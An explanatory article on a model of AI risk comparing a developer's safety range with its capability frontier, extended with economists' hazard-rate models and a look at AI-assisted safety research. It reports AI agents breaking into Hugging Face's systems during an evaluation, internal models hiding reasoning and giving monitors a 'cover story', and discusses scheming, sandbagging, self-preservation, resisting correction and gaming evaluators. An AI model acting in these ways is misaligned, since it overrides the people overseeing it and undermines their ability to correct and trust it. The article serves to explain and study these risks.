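# Safety range and capability frontier: a model of AI risk

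## The model and the concern behind it

The safety range and the capability frontier are the two quantities in a simple model of the risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The capability frontier is the capability level of the most powerful AI systems that a developer, or the world, has built or deployed so far. The safety range covers the levels of capability, up to some limit, that they can build and deploy safely. In the model, people avoid an AI catastrophe only while that limit stays at or above the frontier. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) set out the model that March in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, part of a series of essays on how to keep control of AI systems much more capable than people. Economists gave related ideas a mathematical form in 2026, in preprints whose numbers come from assumed scenarios.

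Carlsmith describes this as a highly simplified toy model. It does not forecast anything by itself, but it lets people who disagree about AI express their disagreements in terms of the same few quantities and see which kinds of work affect each one.

### What people fear

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use "general-purpose" for systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. For example, a single system may write prose and computer code and answer expert-level science questions. Many frontier systems now work as agents, which take a goal and carry out a long series of steps towards it, running programs and using the internet. Companies that build frontier systems include OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

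Developers train such a system on large amounts of data, then adjust it by rewarding the outputs they want, rather than writing out its behaviour by hand. They cannot fully predict or control the result. A system is misaligned if its goals conflict with its developers' intentions. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. First, the goal a developer sets may be a poor substitute for the intended one. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making the answers any more correct. Second, the model may learn the wrong goal from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

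An agent that walks past a coin is harmless, but the same kind of error is worrying in a system that can plan. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises the reasoning: an agent that is sufficiently directed towards a goal will tend to acquire resources, preserve itself and resist interference, because these help with almost any goal. A misaligned agent of this kind therefore has a reason to resist correction, and a capable enough one also has the means. *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (Carlsmith, 2025) considers superintelligent agents, whose abilities far exceed those of humans, and likens them to adults among children, "except much more so".

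The feared outcome is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer stop or correct them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds the condition that there is no clear path back to control. It also allows that people could cede control passively, for instance by delegating more and more decisions and no longer keeping track of them, or that AI systems could actively undermine the measures that constrain them.

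The experimental evidence for the second route is suggestive but rather thin. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 recent studies of eight properties that could contribute to it, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication (a system making working copies of itself). Three members of the team independently rated whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole property and had findings that would carry over to the real world. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on this evidence, a rating of the evidence's strength rather than the probability of loss of control. The rating is low in large part because the test conditions were artificial, and no study scored high on carrying over to the real world. The systems tested also date from mid-2025 or earlier.

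The review is now partly out of date. In July 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that stores open-source models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, counts this among the "significant loss of control events" already under way. It was not one by the stricter definition, since the breach ended after about two and a half days and OpenAI then investigated and explained it. OpenAI also described the agents' actions as a by-product of their attempts to solve the evaluation, which is quite different from seeking power. But the agents attacked a real company's machines, which at least partly answers the complaint about artificial tests.

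People inside the companies seem worried too. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported in November that more than two dozen sources see a widening gap between what the best systems can do and people's ability to control them. The sources are anonymous, so readers cannot check how representative they are. Experts disagree about the danger. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, expects that building superintelligence with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong". Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown and worries more about a few companies controlling what people read.

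### One scale, a frontier and a range

The model is more or less about the gap those insiders describe. Carlsmith first places all AI systems on a single rough scale of capability. The scale covers both what a system can do and its "affordances", meaning what people allow and equip it to do. A system that can only answer questions in a chat window therefore sits lower than the same system with internet access and permission to run code.

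Bengio and colleagues name three features of a system's surroundings that affect the risk of loss of control: how critical the processes it interacts with are, what resources it can reach, and which actions it is authorized to take. For example, a system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks. A developer can therefore raise its own frontier without any new training, by giving an existing model more permissions.

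A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has developed or deployed so far. An unreleased model can therefore set the frontier, in which case the public sees only models somewhat behind it. This matters now because Mills's sources say that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

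The safety range also depends on what standard of safety one uses. Carlsmith notes that safe deployment is a matter of degree, and that the model works with any fixed standard, such as a given probability of failure. A developer that tolerates a 1% chance of losing control of a system will have more systems within its range than one that tolerates 0.1%, even if the two are equally skilled. People who agree on every technical fact can therefore still disagree about where the range ends. Carlsmith applies the model to full loss of control, but thinks it extends to milder misbehaviour and to other dangers that grow with capability.

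Because both quantities are on one scale, one can be subtracted from the other. The safety margin is the limit of the safety range minus the capability frontier. While the margin is positive, the developer can safely handle everything it has built, but once it is negative, there is at least one system the developer does not know how to handle safely. Carlsmith calls keeping the frontier within the range "the main game".

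The model does not specify where the limit lies. In a footnote, Carlsmith remarks that someone who thinks the technical problem is easy might put the red line marking the limit quite high, and that someone who thinks AI development is safe by default might not draw one at all. He also makes no claim about how the line has moved over time. LeCun and Scher could both accept the diagram without changing their views, with LeCun putting the line extremely high and Scher putting it well below superintelligence. Even a sceptic who rejects concerns about loss of control can accept the two definitions, because the substantive questions are where the limit lies and how fast it moves.

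Carlsmith states two conditions for developing superintelligence safely. People would have to make enough safety progress to bring superintelligence within the safety range. Until then, they would need enough restraint, and accurate enough evaluation of the risk, to avoid unsafe development. He jokingly compares this to climbing Mount Everest: "keep going up, and don't fall." The comparison is fair because both conditions are easy to state but neither comes with a method.

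Two goals that Carlsmith sets in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* underlie the model: avoiding loss of control, and gaining access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI. He calls achieving both "victory". Achieving the first while giving up some of the main benefits is "costly non-failure", which he would accept if necessary. Never building superintelligent agents would be one example, and would depend entirely on restraint.

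### The three security factors

Carlsmith names three levers, which he calls security factors.

Safety progress is improvement in the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely, which raises the limit of the safety range. One way to achieve it is to shape an AI system's motivations better, so that the system does not want to misbehave. Another is to restrict its options for misbehaving, either by controlling the environment in which it runs or by "hardening" the wider world, for instance by repairing software that a rogue system could attack. A third is to design the system's incentives so that it does better by cooperating. Safety progress also makes a given level of capability cheaper to develop safely, which matters where a company would otherwise be tempted to save money by skipping safety measures.

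Risk evaluation means tracking where the frontier and the limit lie, and forecasting where a given piece of development would put them. Carlsmith's examples include tests for dangerous capabilities and motivations, forecasts that may draw on expert judgement or scaling laws (regularities in how performance grows with computing power and data), and better scientific understanding of AI in general. He also includes safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a particular system is safe enough to use. He admits that risk evaluation overlaps with safety progress here, since making a system safe and knowing whether it is safe are closely related.

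Capability restraint is the ability to steer, slow or stop development so that the frontier stays within the range. It includes caution by individual developers and limits on the computing power, money or talent available to them. It also includes mutual promises between developers, provided that each can credibly verify what the others do. Governments can also enforce norms and practices. Carlsmith counts protests, boycotts, withdrawals of investment and a wary public as well, because these influence decisions about what to build.

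"Safety range and capability frontier: a model of AI risk" illustrates its model with an expedition into a dark cave. Parts of the cave are covered in slime that gives off poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat-lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, but the slime is hard to see and their flashlight is weak. The slime represents loss of control, the heat-lamp safety progress, and the flashlight risk evaluation. Restraint is the ability to stand still until the path is clear, or to walk around the worst patches. An explorer with an excellent lamp but no flashlight still steps in the slime, as does one who sees it clearly but has a crowd pushing from behind.

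Developers had a practical version of the rule before the essay. On 26 September 2023 the evaluation organization METR, then called ARC Evals, published its account of the responsible scaling policy, a document in which a developer states what level of AI capability it is prepared to handle safely with its current protective measures, and under what conditions going further would be too dangerous. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability as the five components of a good policy. These closely resemble the later model. Limits and protections describe the safety range, evaluation corresponds to risk evaluation, and response corresponds to restraint, including a readiness to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* dates the company's first policy to 19 September, a week earlier, and highlights its commitment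 to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its scaling outstripped its ability to comply with its safety procedures. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and worried that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead. It therefore allowed a developer to continue in some such cases if the developer said openly that its scaling was no longer safe. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated documents of this general kind in 2025.

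### One developer's range and a civilization's

A policy of that sort binds a single company, and so far the model has included only one developer. In reality, each developer has its own capability frontier and its own safety range. The leading developer may be well inside its range while a rival with a weaker system and much weaker safety methods is already outside its own. Carlsmith points out that one developer's caution does not guarantee another's, and that each may take greater risks for fear that the other will gain power or market share.

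Still, every developer's range depends partly on the work of others. Published research on controlling AI systems extends the range of every developer with the resources to apply it. Shared tests help all developers evaluate their risks, and norms, agreements and laws influence them from outside. Carlsmith defines a civilization's safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint as all the individual and collective factors that ultimately determine these three things for each developer. A civilization's range is therefore not the same as that of its most skilful company. Even a brilliant safety method extends only one company's range if that company keeps it secret.

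Beneath all this Carlsmith puts a catch-all that he calls backdrop capacity, the degree to which a civilization is strong and functional in general. He has in mind:

- economic growth, abundance and technological progress
- the health, education and happiness of the population
- the quality of public discussion, forecasting and science
- the quality and trustworthiness of government, the legal system and other core institutions
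- the supply of good thinking and good advice
- the ability to coordinate and to settle conflicts
- virtues such as wisdom, prudence and integrity

Backdrop capacity includes things as varied as happiness and the legal system, which arguably makes it too broad to explain much, but these things do affect how well a society can handle AI risk. A government that cannot enforce ordinary law will not enforce a limit on AI training, and a country whose experts nobody trusts will have trouble acting on a bad test result. Carlsmith expects that advanced AI could significantly improve backdrop capacity and could also degrade it.

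### How hard the problem is, and how well people respond

Whether all these efforts are enough depends on how hard it is to make AI safe, which no one chooses. Carlsmith calls the technical facts that determine this difficulty the problem profile. He distinguishes it from the competence profile, the range of such facts that a civilization would manage to handle, which he says is much more "up to us".

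His examples of the first are which kinds of training lead by default to "scheming", where an AI system feigns good behaviour while it pursues other ends; how errors in the training signal turn into misalignment; and how much performance a developer gives up by keeping an agent's reasoning legible to humans. The third already has consequences. Mills's sources describe advanced internal models that show less of their reasoning as they improve, and sometimes produce a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If keeping reasoning legible turns out to reduce performance a lot, that is bad luck that policy can't change, and the only choice left is whether to accept the loss.

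In terms of the two quantities, a harder problem means that the limit of the safety range starts lower, or that the same amount of safety research raises it by less. The overall chance of avoiding failure combines both profiles:

P(no failure) = sum over all problem profiles of P(profile) × P(no failure, given that profile)

Some invented percentages illustrate the formula. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the problem is easy, a 30% chance that it is middling and a 20% chance that it is very hard. Suppose also that civilization would avoid failure in 95% of easy cases, 60% of middling cases and 10% of very hard cases. The overall chance of avoiding failure is then 67.5%. Work that raises the middling figure from 60% to 80% adds 6 percentage points. Work that raises the very hard figure from 10% to 30% adds only 4, and is probably more difficult.

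This is why Carlsmith wants to raise competence wherever the expected gain is greatest, rather than insist on safety under every conceivable set of facts. He warns that demanding "provably safe" systems can draw effort away from duller measures that would help. He also thinks that planning for a world where anyone can turn an old iPhone into a superintelligence that can easily take over could lead to highly coercive global government. However, the argument is sensitive to the first set of percentages. Someone who considers the very hard case the most likely will rank the same projects in the opposite order. Carlsmith himself finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, and he criticizes approaches that seem to have no plan for that case except to die.

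The disagreement extends to strategy. Carlsmith discusses "waystations", intermediate goals that would make the rest of the path easier. As he understands it, MIRI's leadership favours a global pause first, followed by the enhancement of human intelligence, so that more able people can work on the problem. Others would aim for safe access to AI systems that fall short of superintelligence but can help to align their successors. The first plan relies on restraint to hold the capability frontier still, possibly for a long time, while the second lets the frontier rise and depends on the limit of the safety range rising with it. Reaching either waystation would still leave open what to do next.

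### An example in invented units

The two speeds are easiest to compare with numbers. There is no unit for AI capability, so the numbers here are made up. For simplicity, each quantity grows at a constant rate.

If the limit of the safety range starts 12 units above the frontier and gains 6 units a year while the frontier gains 10, the margin shrinks by 4 units a year and reaches zero after 3 years. In general, the time until the two meet is the starting margin divided by the difference between their speeds. If the limit rises at least as fast as the frontier, they never meet.

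| Case | Starting margin | Frontier's gain per year | Limit's gain per year | Years until they meet | Frontier's total gain by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 12 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 30 |
| Faster safety progress | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 60 |
| Capability restraint | 12 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 48 |
| True margin smaller than believed | 4 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| AI help that favours capability | 12 | 14 | 8 | 2 | 28 |

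Raising the limit's growth from 6 to 8 doubles the time until the frontier reaches it, to 6 years. Cutting the frontier's growth from 10 to 8 has the same effect, because only the difference between the two speeds matters and either change halves it. A further change of 2 units on either side would make the speeds equal. Over those 6 years, though, the frontier rises by 60 units with faster safety progress and by 48 with restraint. This gives anyone who cares about the benefits of AI a reason to prefer faster safety progress, if it is achievable.

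The case of the smaller margin is about risk evaluation. Everything else is the same, but the true margin was 4 units all along, so the frontier passes the limit after 1 year. A developer that still believes the margin is 12 units, and plans to stop just in time in year 3, will stop two years late and 8 units past the limit, even though it restrains itself as planned.

In the last case, AI systems help with both kinds of research. They raise the limit's growth from 6 to 8 units a year, the same improvement that doubled the time before, but they also raise the frontier's growth from 10 to 14. The two now meet after 2 years instead of 3, even though safety research is a third faster. To keep the original 3 years, AI help would have to raise the limit's growth by as much as the frontier's, to 10 units a year instead of 8.

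The arithmetic gives only the date of the meeting. The danger of each further year would depend on the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet.

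## What happens when the frontier passes the safety range

In Carlsmith's model, a developer is either within its safety range or past it. The model doesn't measure how much worse it is to be far past the limit than just past it, or to stay there for two years rather than two weeks. Economists who modelled similar situations in 2026 needed to quantify both, so they gave each position a hazard rate.

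### From a rate to a probability

Hazard rates can be added up over time, but the total is higher than the probability of a catastrophe. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year. The cumulative hazard, H, is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of the catastrophe happening that year is 1 − e^(−H), or about 11%. The probability is a little less than 12% because the catastrophe can happen only once, so December's hazard matters only if the catastrophe hasn't already happened.

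The correction hardly matters unless the cumulative hazard is large. A cumulative hazard of 1 means a 63% probability of catastrophe, and a cumulative hazard of 2 means 86%. A monthly hazard rate can also exceed 1. At a steady rate of 1.2 a month, the probability of catastrophe within a month would be about 70%, not 120%.

H is useful because one can add the cumulative hazards of different periods and convert only the total to a probability. For example, two successive periods with a 50% risk each have a cumulative hazard of 0.69 apiece. The total is 1.39, which converts to a 75% risk.

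### Why a pause past the limit is still dangerous

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) keeps a sharp safety limit but lets the danger grow as the frontier moves past it. The paper models two competing firms to study when they would hold back without a government making them. The capability frontier, A, is the leading firm's capability. Each firm chooses a speed of development between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). The safety threshold, X, rises at a constant speed g, strictly between 0 and 1, so a firm at full speed always advances faster than the threshold.

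The distance D = A − X is the safety margin with its sign reversed. The hazard is zero when D is zero or negative and positive when D is positive, and it never falls as D grows. It may jump as soon as the frontier passes the safety range, which would represent a danger that appears all at once. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it.

Suppose the leading firm is above the threshold and stops advancing. Its capability stays fixed, so only progress in safety can close the distance D between its capability and the threshold. Safety advances at speed g and catches up after D/g periods. Until then, the firm still has a system that nobody can handle safely, and the hazard continues.

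Suppose, for example, that the hazard is 0.2 × D per period, with D = 1 and g = 0.5. The pause lasts 1/0.5 = 2 periods. The hazard falls steadily from 0.2 to zero, so it averages 0.1 and adds up to 0.2 over the two periods. The firm therefore faces about an 18% chance of disaster during the pause, even though it did exactly what a cautious firm should do after discovering its mistake.

The alternatives are worse, however. The table compares three things the firm could do from the same starting point.

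| Choice | Distance above the threshold | Risk within 2 periods | Risk within 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, then advance at the speed of safety | Falls from 1 to 0, then stays there | 18% | 18% |
| Advance at the speed of safety from the start | Stays at 1 | 33% | 86% |
| Race | Grows by 0.5 per period | 45% | Over 99% |

Pacing, the middle row, means holding development to the speed at which safety advances. It involves no danger for a firm that starts at the threshold. A firm that starts above the threshold has to let safety catch up before it paces. Otherwise it stays the same distance above the threshold indefinitely, and the danger accumulates.

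With this kind of hazard, the cumulative hazard of a pause is 0.2 × D²/(2g). A firm that overshoots by 2 units instead of 1 waits twice as long at twice the average hazard, so its cumulative hazard is four times as high, at 0.8, which means a 55% chance of disaster. Small overshoots are therefore much less dangerous than large ones. This is less true if the hazard jumps at the threshold. If being above the threshold added 0.05 to the hazard in each period, the original two-period pause would carry a 26% risk of disaster instead of 18%.

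Two of this model's simplifications are questionable. The first is that capability can never go down. A real developer can withdraw a dangerous AI system, and AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from August 2026, recommends this for a developer that catches its models doing something clearly misaligned. Withdrawal could end the danger sooner than D/g, if the system cooperates and no copy of it is running elsewhere. The second is that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, so a firm that pauses gets just as much safety if its staff do nothing as it would if they all worked on the problem.

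### Danger from staying and danger from climbing

Gan's model, published as a preprint in November 2026, makes safety depend on the work that goes into it. It also separates two sources of danger that Fudenberg and Koh do not. His equation is:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is the frontier's capability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, and 1 is an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Speed is how much F rises per month.

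The term h(F) is state hazard, the danger per month of having a system of capability F in the world. The longer the system runs, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. The term k(F) is step hazard, the danger per unit of capability gained, which comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. The two may be hard to tell apart in practice, since testing a newly trained system could count as either, but speed affects them very differently in the equation.

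Suppose that over some stretch of capability the state hazard is 0.02 a month and the step hazard totals 0.1. A developer that covers the stretch in 5 months faces 0.1 of each, for a total hazard of 0.2 and a risk of 18%. A developer that takes 10 months faces 0.2 of state hazard and the same 0.1 of step hazard, for a total of 0.3 and a risk of 26%. Slowing down raises the risk here because the developer spends longer at each capability level and the step hazard stays the same. A slowdown reduces risk only if something done in the extra months lowers the hazards by more than the delay adds.

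S is safety knowledge, the accumulated results of safety research. Gan measures it only by its effect on hazard. Adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S halves the hazard of every system, at every capability and speed. In the example above, if the slower developer built up 0.69 of safety knowledge before starting, its total would fall from 0.3 to 0.15, less than the faster developer's 0.2.

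The distinction between the two hazards predates these models, and Gan credits it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's discussion of the book, Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI. This was a big part of why he considered fast progress in computer hardware undesirable, since there is little reason to hurry if waiting is fairly safe and the transition to advanced AI is the dangerous part.

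Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about technology in general. They point out that faster development reduces the time spent at each level of technology and makes societies rich sooner, and richer societies are willing to sacrifice more for safety. Their slides for a January 2025 conference separate "state risk" from "transition risk", which corresponds to step hazard. Stagnation is perfectly safe only if a civilization has no dangerous technology. By December 2025, they were arguing that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and could easily be high.

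Whether this carries over to AI depends on whether the danger ends when the frontier reaches 1. In his main scenario, Gan assumes that it does, for example because a system of that capability, still under control, could help align its successors. The scenario therefore counts hazard only until that point. Hurrying has some appeal if there is a safe state to reach, but otherwise it only brings a developer to the most dangerous state sooner.

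Speed could also affect the risk of the climb itself. According to a later version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), bringing risky experiments forward leaves their cumulative risk unchanged unless the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. Crossing one unit of capability takes 1/speed months, so if the hazard per month is k × speed, the total is k at any speed. If the hazard per month is k × speed², the total is k × speed, so a developer that goes twice as fast takes on twice the step hazard. The second case seems at least plausible for AI, because a hurried developer has less time to examine each system before training the next, but Gan's equation uses the proportional version.

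### A safety range drawn from the equation

There is no sharp limit in Gan's equation. Every system has some hazard, and the hazard grows with capability. But anyone who chooses a ceiling, meaning the highest hazard they will accept, can derive a safety range from it. The limit of the range is the highest F for which

h(F) × e^(−S) ≤ ceiling

This is a numerical version of the fixed safety standard that Carlsmith's model requires. It leaves out step hazard because a developer can always lower that by going more slowly, whereas state hazard remains even when development stops.

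Gan's scenario has a ceiling of 0.0492 a month and an explicit formula for h(F), so the limit can be calculated. Without any safety knowledge, it is at about 0.29 on the capability scale. Each time research halves the hazard, the limit moves up by roughly 0.1. The next table follows a developer that goes at full speed for 18 months with its usual small safety effort. The table's numbers all come from an assumed scenario and are not forecasts.

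| Month | Safety knowledge S | Limit of the safety range | Capability frontier | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 12 | 1.03 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 15 | 1.29 | 0.49 | 0.49 | About 0 |
| 18 | 1.55 | 0.53 | 1.00 | −0.47 |

For the first six months the margin hardly changes. An observer at that point could reasonably conclude that safety research was keeping up. The frontier then overtakes the limit just before month 15, and within three more months it is nearly half the scale ahead. Safety research didn't slow down. The frontier sped up, because computing power kept growing and because each system made the research behind the next one faster. (With step hazard included, the total goes over the ceiling sooner, at month 13.1.)

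The hazard follows the same pattern, rising on this path from 0.0047 a month at the start to 1.20 a month by month 18. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in roughly the last three months, after the frontier has passed the limit.

The two models differ in how hazard grows beyond the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each further unit of distance adds no more hazard than the one before. In Gan's scenario, the unprotected state hazard roughly doubles with every tenth of the capability scale and grows about 1,200-fold from one end to the other. If Gan is closer to the truth, large overshoots are far worse than Fudenberg and Koh's model would suggest. Both shapes are assumptions, and neither paper has data to settle which is more accurate.

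A developer can stay within a range defined by a monthly ceiling and still run a high risk of catastrophe. If its hazard stayed at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month, the chance of catastrophe would be 4.8% in the first month and about 45% over a year. Gan's ceiling works out at about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. The AI Futures Project's example of a cap is lower, at 1% existential risk per company per month, yet the project calls it enormously high. For comparison, it cites the US aviation regulator's limit on catastrophic failure conditions in aircraft, one in a billion per flight-hour.

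### How much safety knowledge the last system needs

The most capable system on Gan's scale has an unprotected state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. At that rate, catastrophe within a month would be about 94% likely. To bring the system within the safety range, the developer needs enough safety knowledge to cut its hazard by a factor of 57:

S ≥ ln(2.82 / 0.0492) ≈ 4.05

This is about 5.8 halvings. The full-speed developer in the table has only 1.55 by month 18.

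How long this takes depends on how quickly research produces safety knowledge. In the scenario, a developer that devotes its usual 5% of computing power to safety gains 0.086 of this knowledge a month, and each month's gain removes 8.3% of all later hazard. At that rate it would need 47 months to gain the full 4.05. If it devoted all its computing power to safety, 20 times the usual amount, it would learn only 2.74 times as fast, because Gan assumes that half of normal learning needs no dedicated computing power and the other half has diminishing returns. Halving the later hazard would then take 2.9 months, and gaining the full 4.05 would take at least 17.2 months.

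The 17.2 months is an optimistic minimum, because a developer that uses all its computing power on safety for that long has none left to build the system it is preparing for. It also doesn't include step hazard. In the scenario, reaching the top of the scale at full speed doubles the hazard at the last moment, so the hazard must be halved once more, which takes another 2.9 months.

Gan took several of his inputs from the AI Futures Project, which had offered them only "for the sake of example" and stressed its uncertainty about the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment. He chose others himself and fitted the rest so that the scenario would match the borrowed figures.

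| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Time from Automated Coder to the top of the scale at full speed | 18 months | Borrowed judgment |
| Chance of catastrophe over that time | 75% | Borrowed judgment |
| Chance of catastrophe if a regulator caps each company's risk | About 40% | Borrowed judgment |
| Number of frontier companies | 3 | Borrowed judgment |
| How the capped case works | 12-month pause at the start, with no growth in computing power | Gan's assumption |
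| Growth of computing power | Doubles every 6 months | Gan's assumption |
| Use of computing power at full speed | 50% capability research, 5% safety research, 45% customers | Gan's assumption |
| Make-up of the hazard | Half state, half step; three quarters of it in the upper half of the scale | Gan's assumption |
| Monthly effect of safety research | Removes 8.3% of later hazard | Fitted |
| Scale of the hazard | 2.82 a month for the final system's state hazard | Fitted |

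The most important number is the 8.3% of hazard that safety research removes each month in this scenario. It follows from two illustrative guesses about risk, 75% and 40%, and Gan's assumption that a year's pause explains the whole difference. A fall in risk from 75% to 40% means a fall in cumulative hazard from 1.39 to 0.51. Waiting adds about 0.02, so the year's research must reduce the rest to 0.49, or 36% of what it was, which requires removing 8.3% a month for 12 months.

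The minimum depends heavily on the guesses. If the capped case left a risk of 60% instead of 40%, with the ceiling unchanged, Gan's equations would give a minimum of about 32 months instead of 17.2. The level of danger matters less. If full speed carried a risk of 25% instead of 75%, with the ceiling and the monthly 8.3% unchanged, the minimum would fall to about 10.5 months. The hazard enters through a logarithm, so a system that is twice as dangerous needs only one more halving, whereas research that is half as productive takes twice as long over every halving.

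Gan also checks a slower case, with 36 months at full speed instead of 18. The requirement does not ease, because the unprotected hazard of the final system rises to 9.08 a month and the ceiling tightens to 0.0358, which makes the minimum about 24 months. This is mostly an artefact of the fitting. The developer builds up much more safety knowledge over 36 months, so the underlying danger has to be greater for the risk to still come out at 75%. The slower case is still easier overall, because the developer has twice as long to learn.

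### Whether anyone has measured these quantities

All of this arithmetic assumes that capability and safety can go on the same scale. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, examine that assumption more directly than the economists do. They define a capability–control gap:

G = C_AI − C_control

C_AI stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems. C_control stands for the combined ability of developers, governments, institutions and technical systems to understand, evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt what AI does. This is conceptually similar to Fudenberg and Koh's distance D.

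Sienicki and Sienicki say that one quantity can be subtracted from the other only if both have fixed definitions on a common scale for a particular assessment. Neither has an agreed measure, so they regard G as conceptual shorthand. They also warn against reading too much into changes in the gap. A widening gap may still leave adequate protection for a while, and a constant gap may already be too wide. A closing gap can stay dangerous until it has closed, as the two-period pause showed. Neither the gap nor its rate of growth is a probability of catastrophe.

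The same caution applies to delays in safety work. Sienicki and Sienicki compare the usual time between significant changes to a system with the time it takes to assess and respond to each one. If a developer gives its system new tools every month and a proper assessment takes three months, the safeguards are always out of date. That doesn't prove the safeguards fail, since existing restrictions may cover the new tools, or the developer may wait for the assessment before releasing them. The delay becomes worrying when the developer releases changes before anyone knows their effects.

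Carlsmith's definitions avoid part of this problem, because the limit of his safety range is itself a level of capability. But somebody still has to discover which level that is, and the answer depends on hazards nobody has observed.

Measurement of the frontier is further along. The AI Futures Project suggests tracking it with a score that combines results from many tests, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, and adding private tests that are harder to game. Such a score can show that one system is more capable than another, but it does not come with a function like h(F) to convert it into a monthly chance of catastrophe.

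There is very little data on the safety side, and Gan states that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard. Engineers can estimate the failure rate of an aircraft part by counting failures, but an irreversible loss of control has never happened and could happen only once. Researchers can measure how often a technique reduces some milder misbehaviour, but they can only guess whether halving that misbehaviour in a test also halves the hazard of a much more capable system. The AI Futures Project proposes having several independent assessors estimate each company's risk and taking a weighted average. The result would be in the right units, but it would be a summary of expert judgment.

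## How AI systems could push the safety range outward

The productivity of safety research may soon change, because AI systems now do some of the research. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith places much of his hope in such work. He describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which raises the frontier. In the safety loop, developers use systems they can already handle safely to work on the security factors. That progress lets them safely use stronger systems, which can do more of the same work. He wants the safety loop to outpace the capability loop, or at least to restrain it.

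The safety loop matters most if the capability loop is strong. Suppose AI labour (research and other cognitive work that AI systems do) speeds up capability research while safety research still depends on slow, scarce human labour. Carlsmith then expects the capability frontier to move beyond the safety range quickly, unless developers or governments hold it back.

### From AI labour to a higher limit

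More AI labour raises the limit of the safety range only if it produces results that people or other systems check and developers adopt. Those results also have to work on systems more capable than the ones developers can already handle.

Production can fail because the AI system is bad at research, or because its developer can't get good research out of it. Carlsmith points out that alignment is a young field, with few examples of good work to train on and few experts to give feedback. A scheming system could also do bad work on purpose or hold back good work, which he calls "sandbagging".

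Checking can easily become the bottleneck. Suppose a result takes ten weeks of human work, eight to produce and two to check. If AI does the production ten times as fast, the result takes 2.8 weeks, only 3.6 times as fast overall. Even if production took no time, the result would come only five times as fast. For a larger speedup, AI has to speed up the checking too, and then somebody has to decide whether to trust the AI's checks.

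A developer has little reason to use a safety method that makes its product noticeably worse, and it can't use one that a rival keeps secret. Carlsmith also worries that companies will put too little computing power, money and staff into safety work even when AI systems could do it well.

### Safety research with a score

Some kinds of research are easier for people to check than others. Carlsmith is most optimistic about work with numerical measures of success. Ordinary science is harder to check, since someone has to judge whether an experiment is interesting and whether the data fit the hypothesis. Conceptual research is the hardest to check, because the main way to do so is to think about it. Capability research has many numerical measures of success, which is one reason to expect AI to help with it early.

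Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, turned part of safety research into work of the easiest kind. Their study concerns the most direct way to raise the limit, which is to shape what AI systems want and how they behave. They chose ten failures that public tests can already measure:

- agreeing with a user's false beliefs
- complying with harmful requests in disguise (jailbreaks)
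- obeying instructions hidden in documents
- seeking power
- deceiving people
- making claims that a source does not support
- letting a person's demographic group influence the answer
- revealing private information
- exploiting a proxy for the goal
- concealing uncertainty

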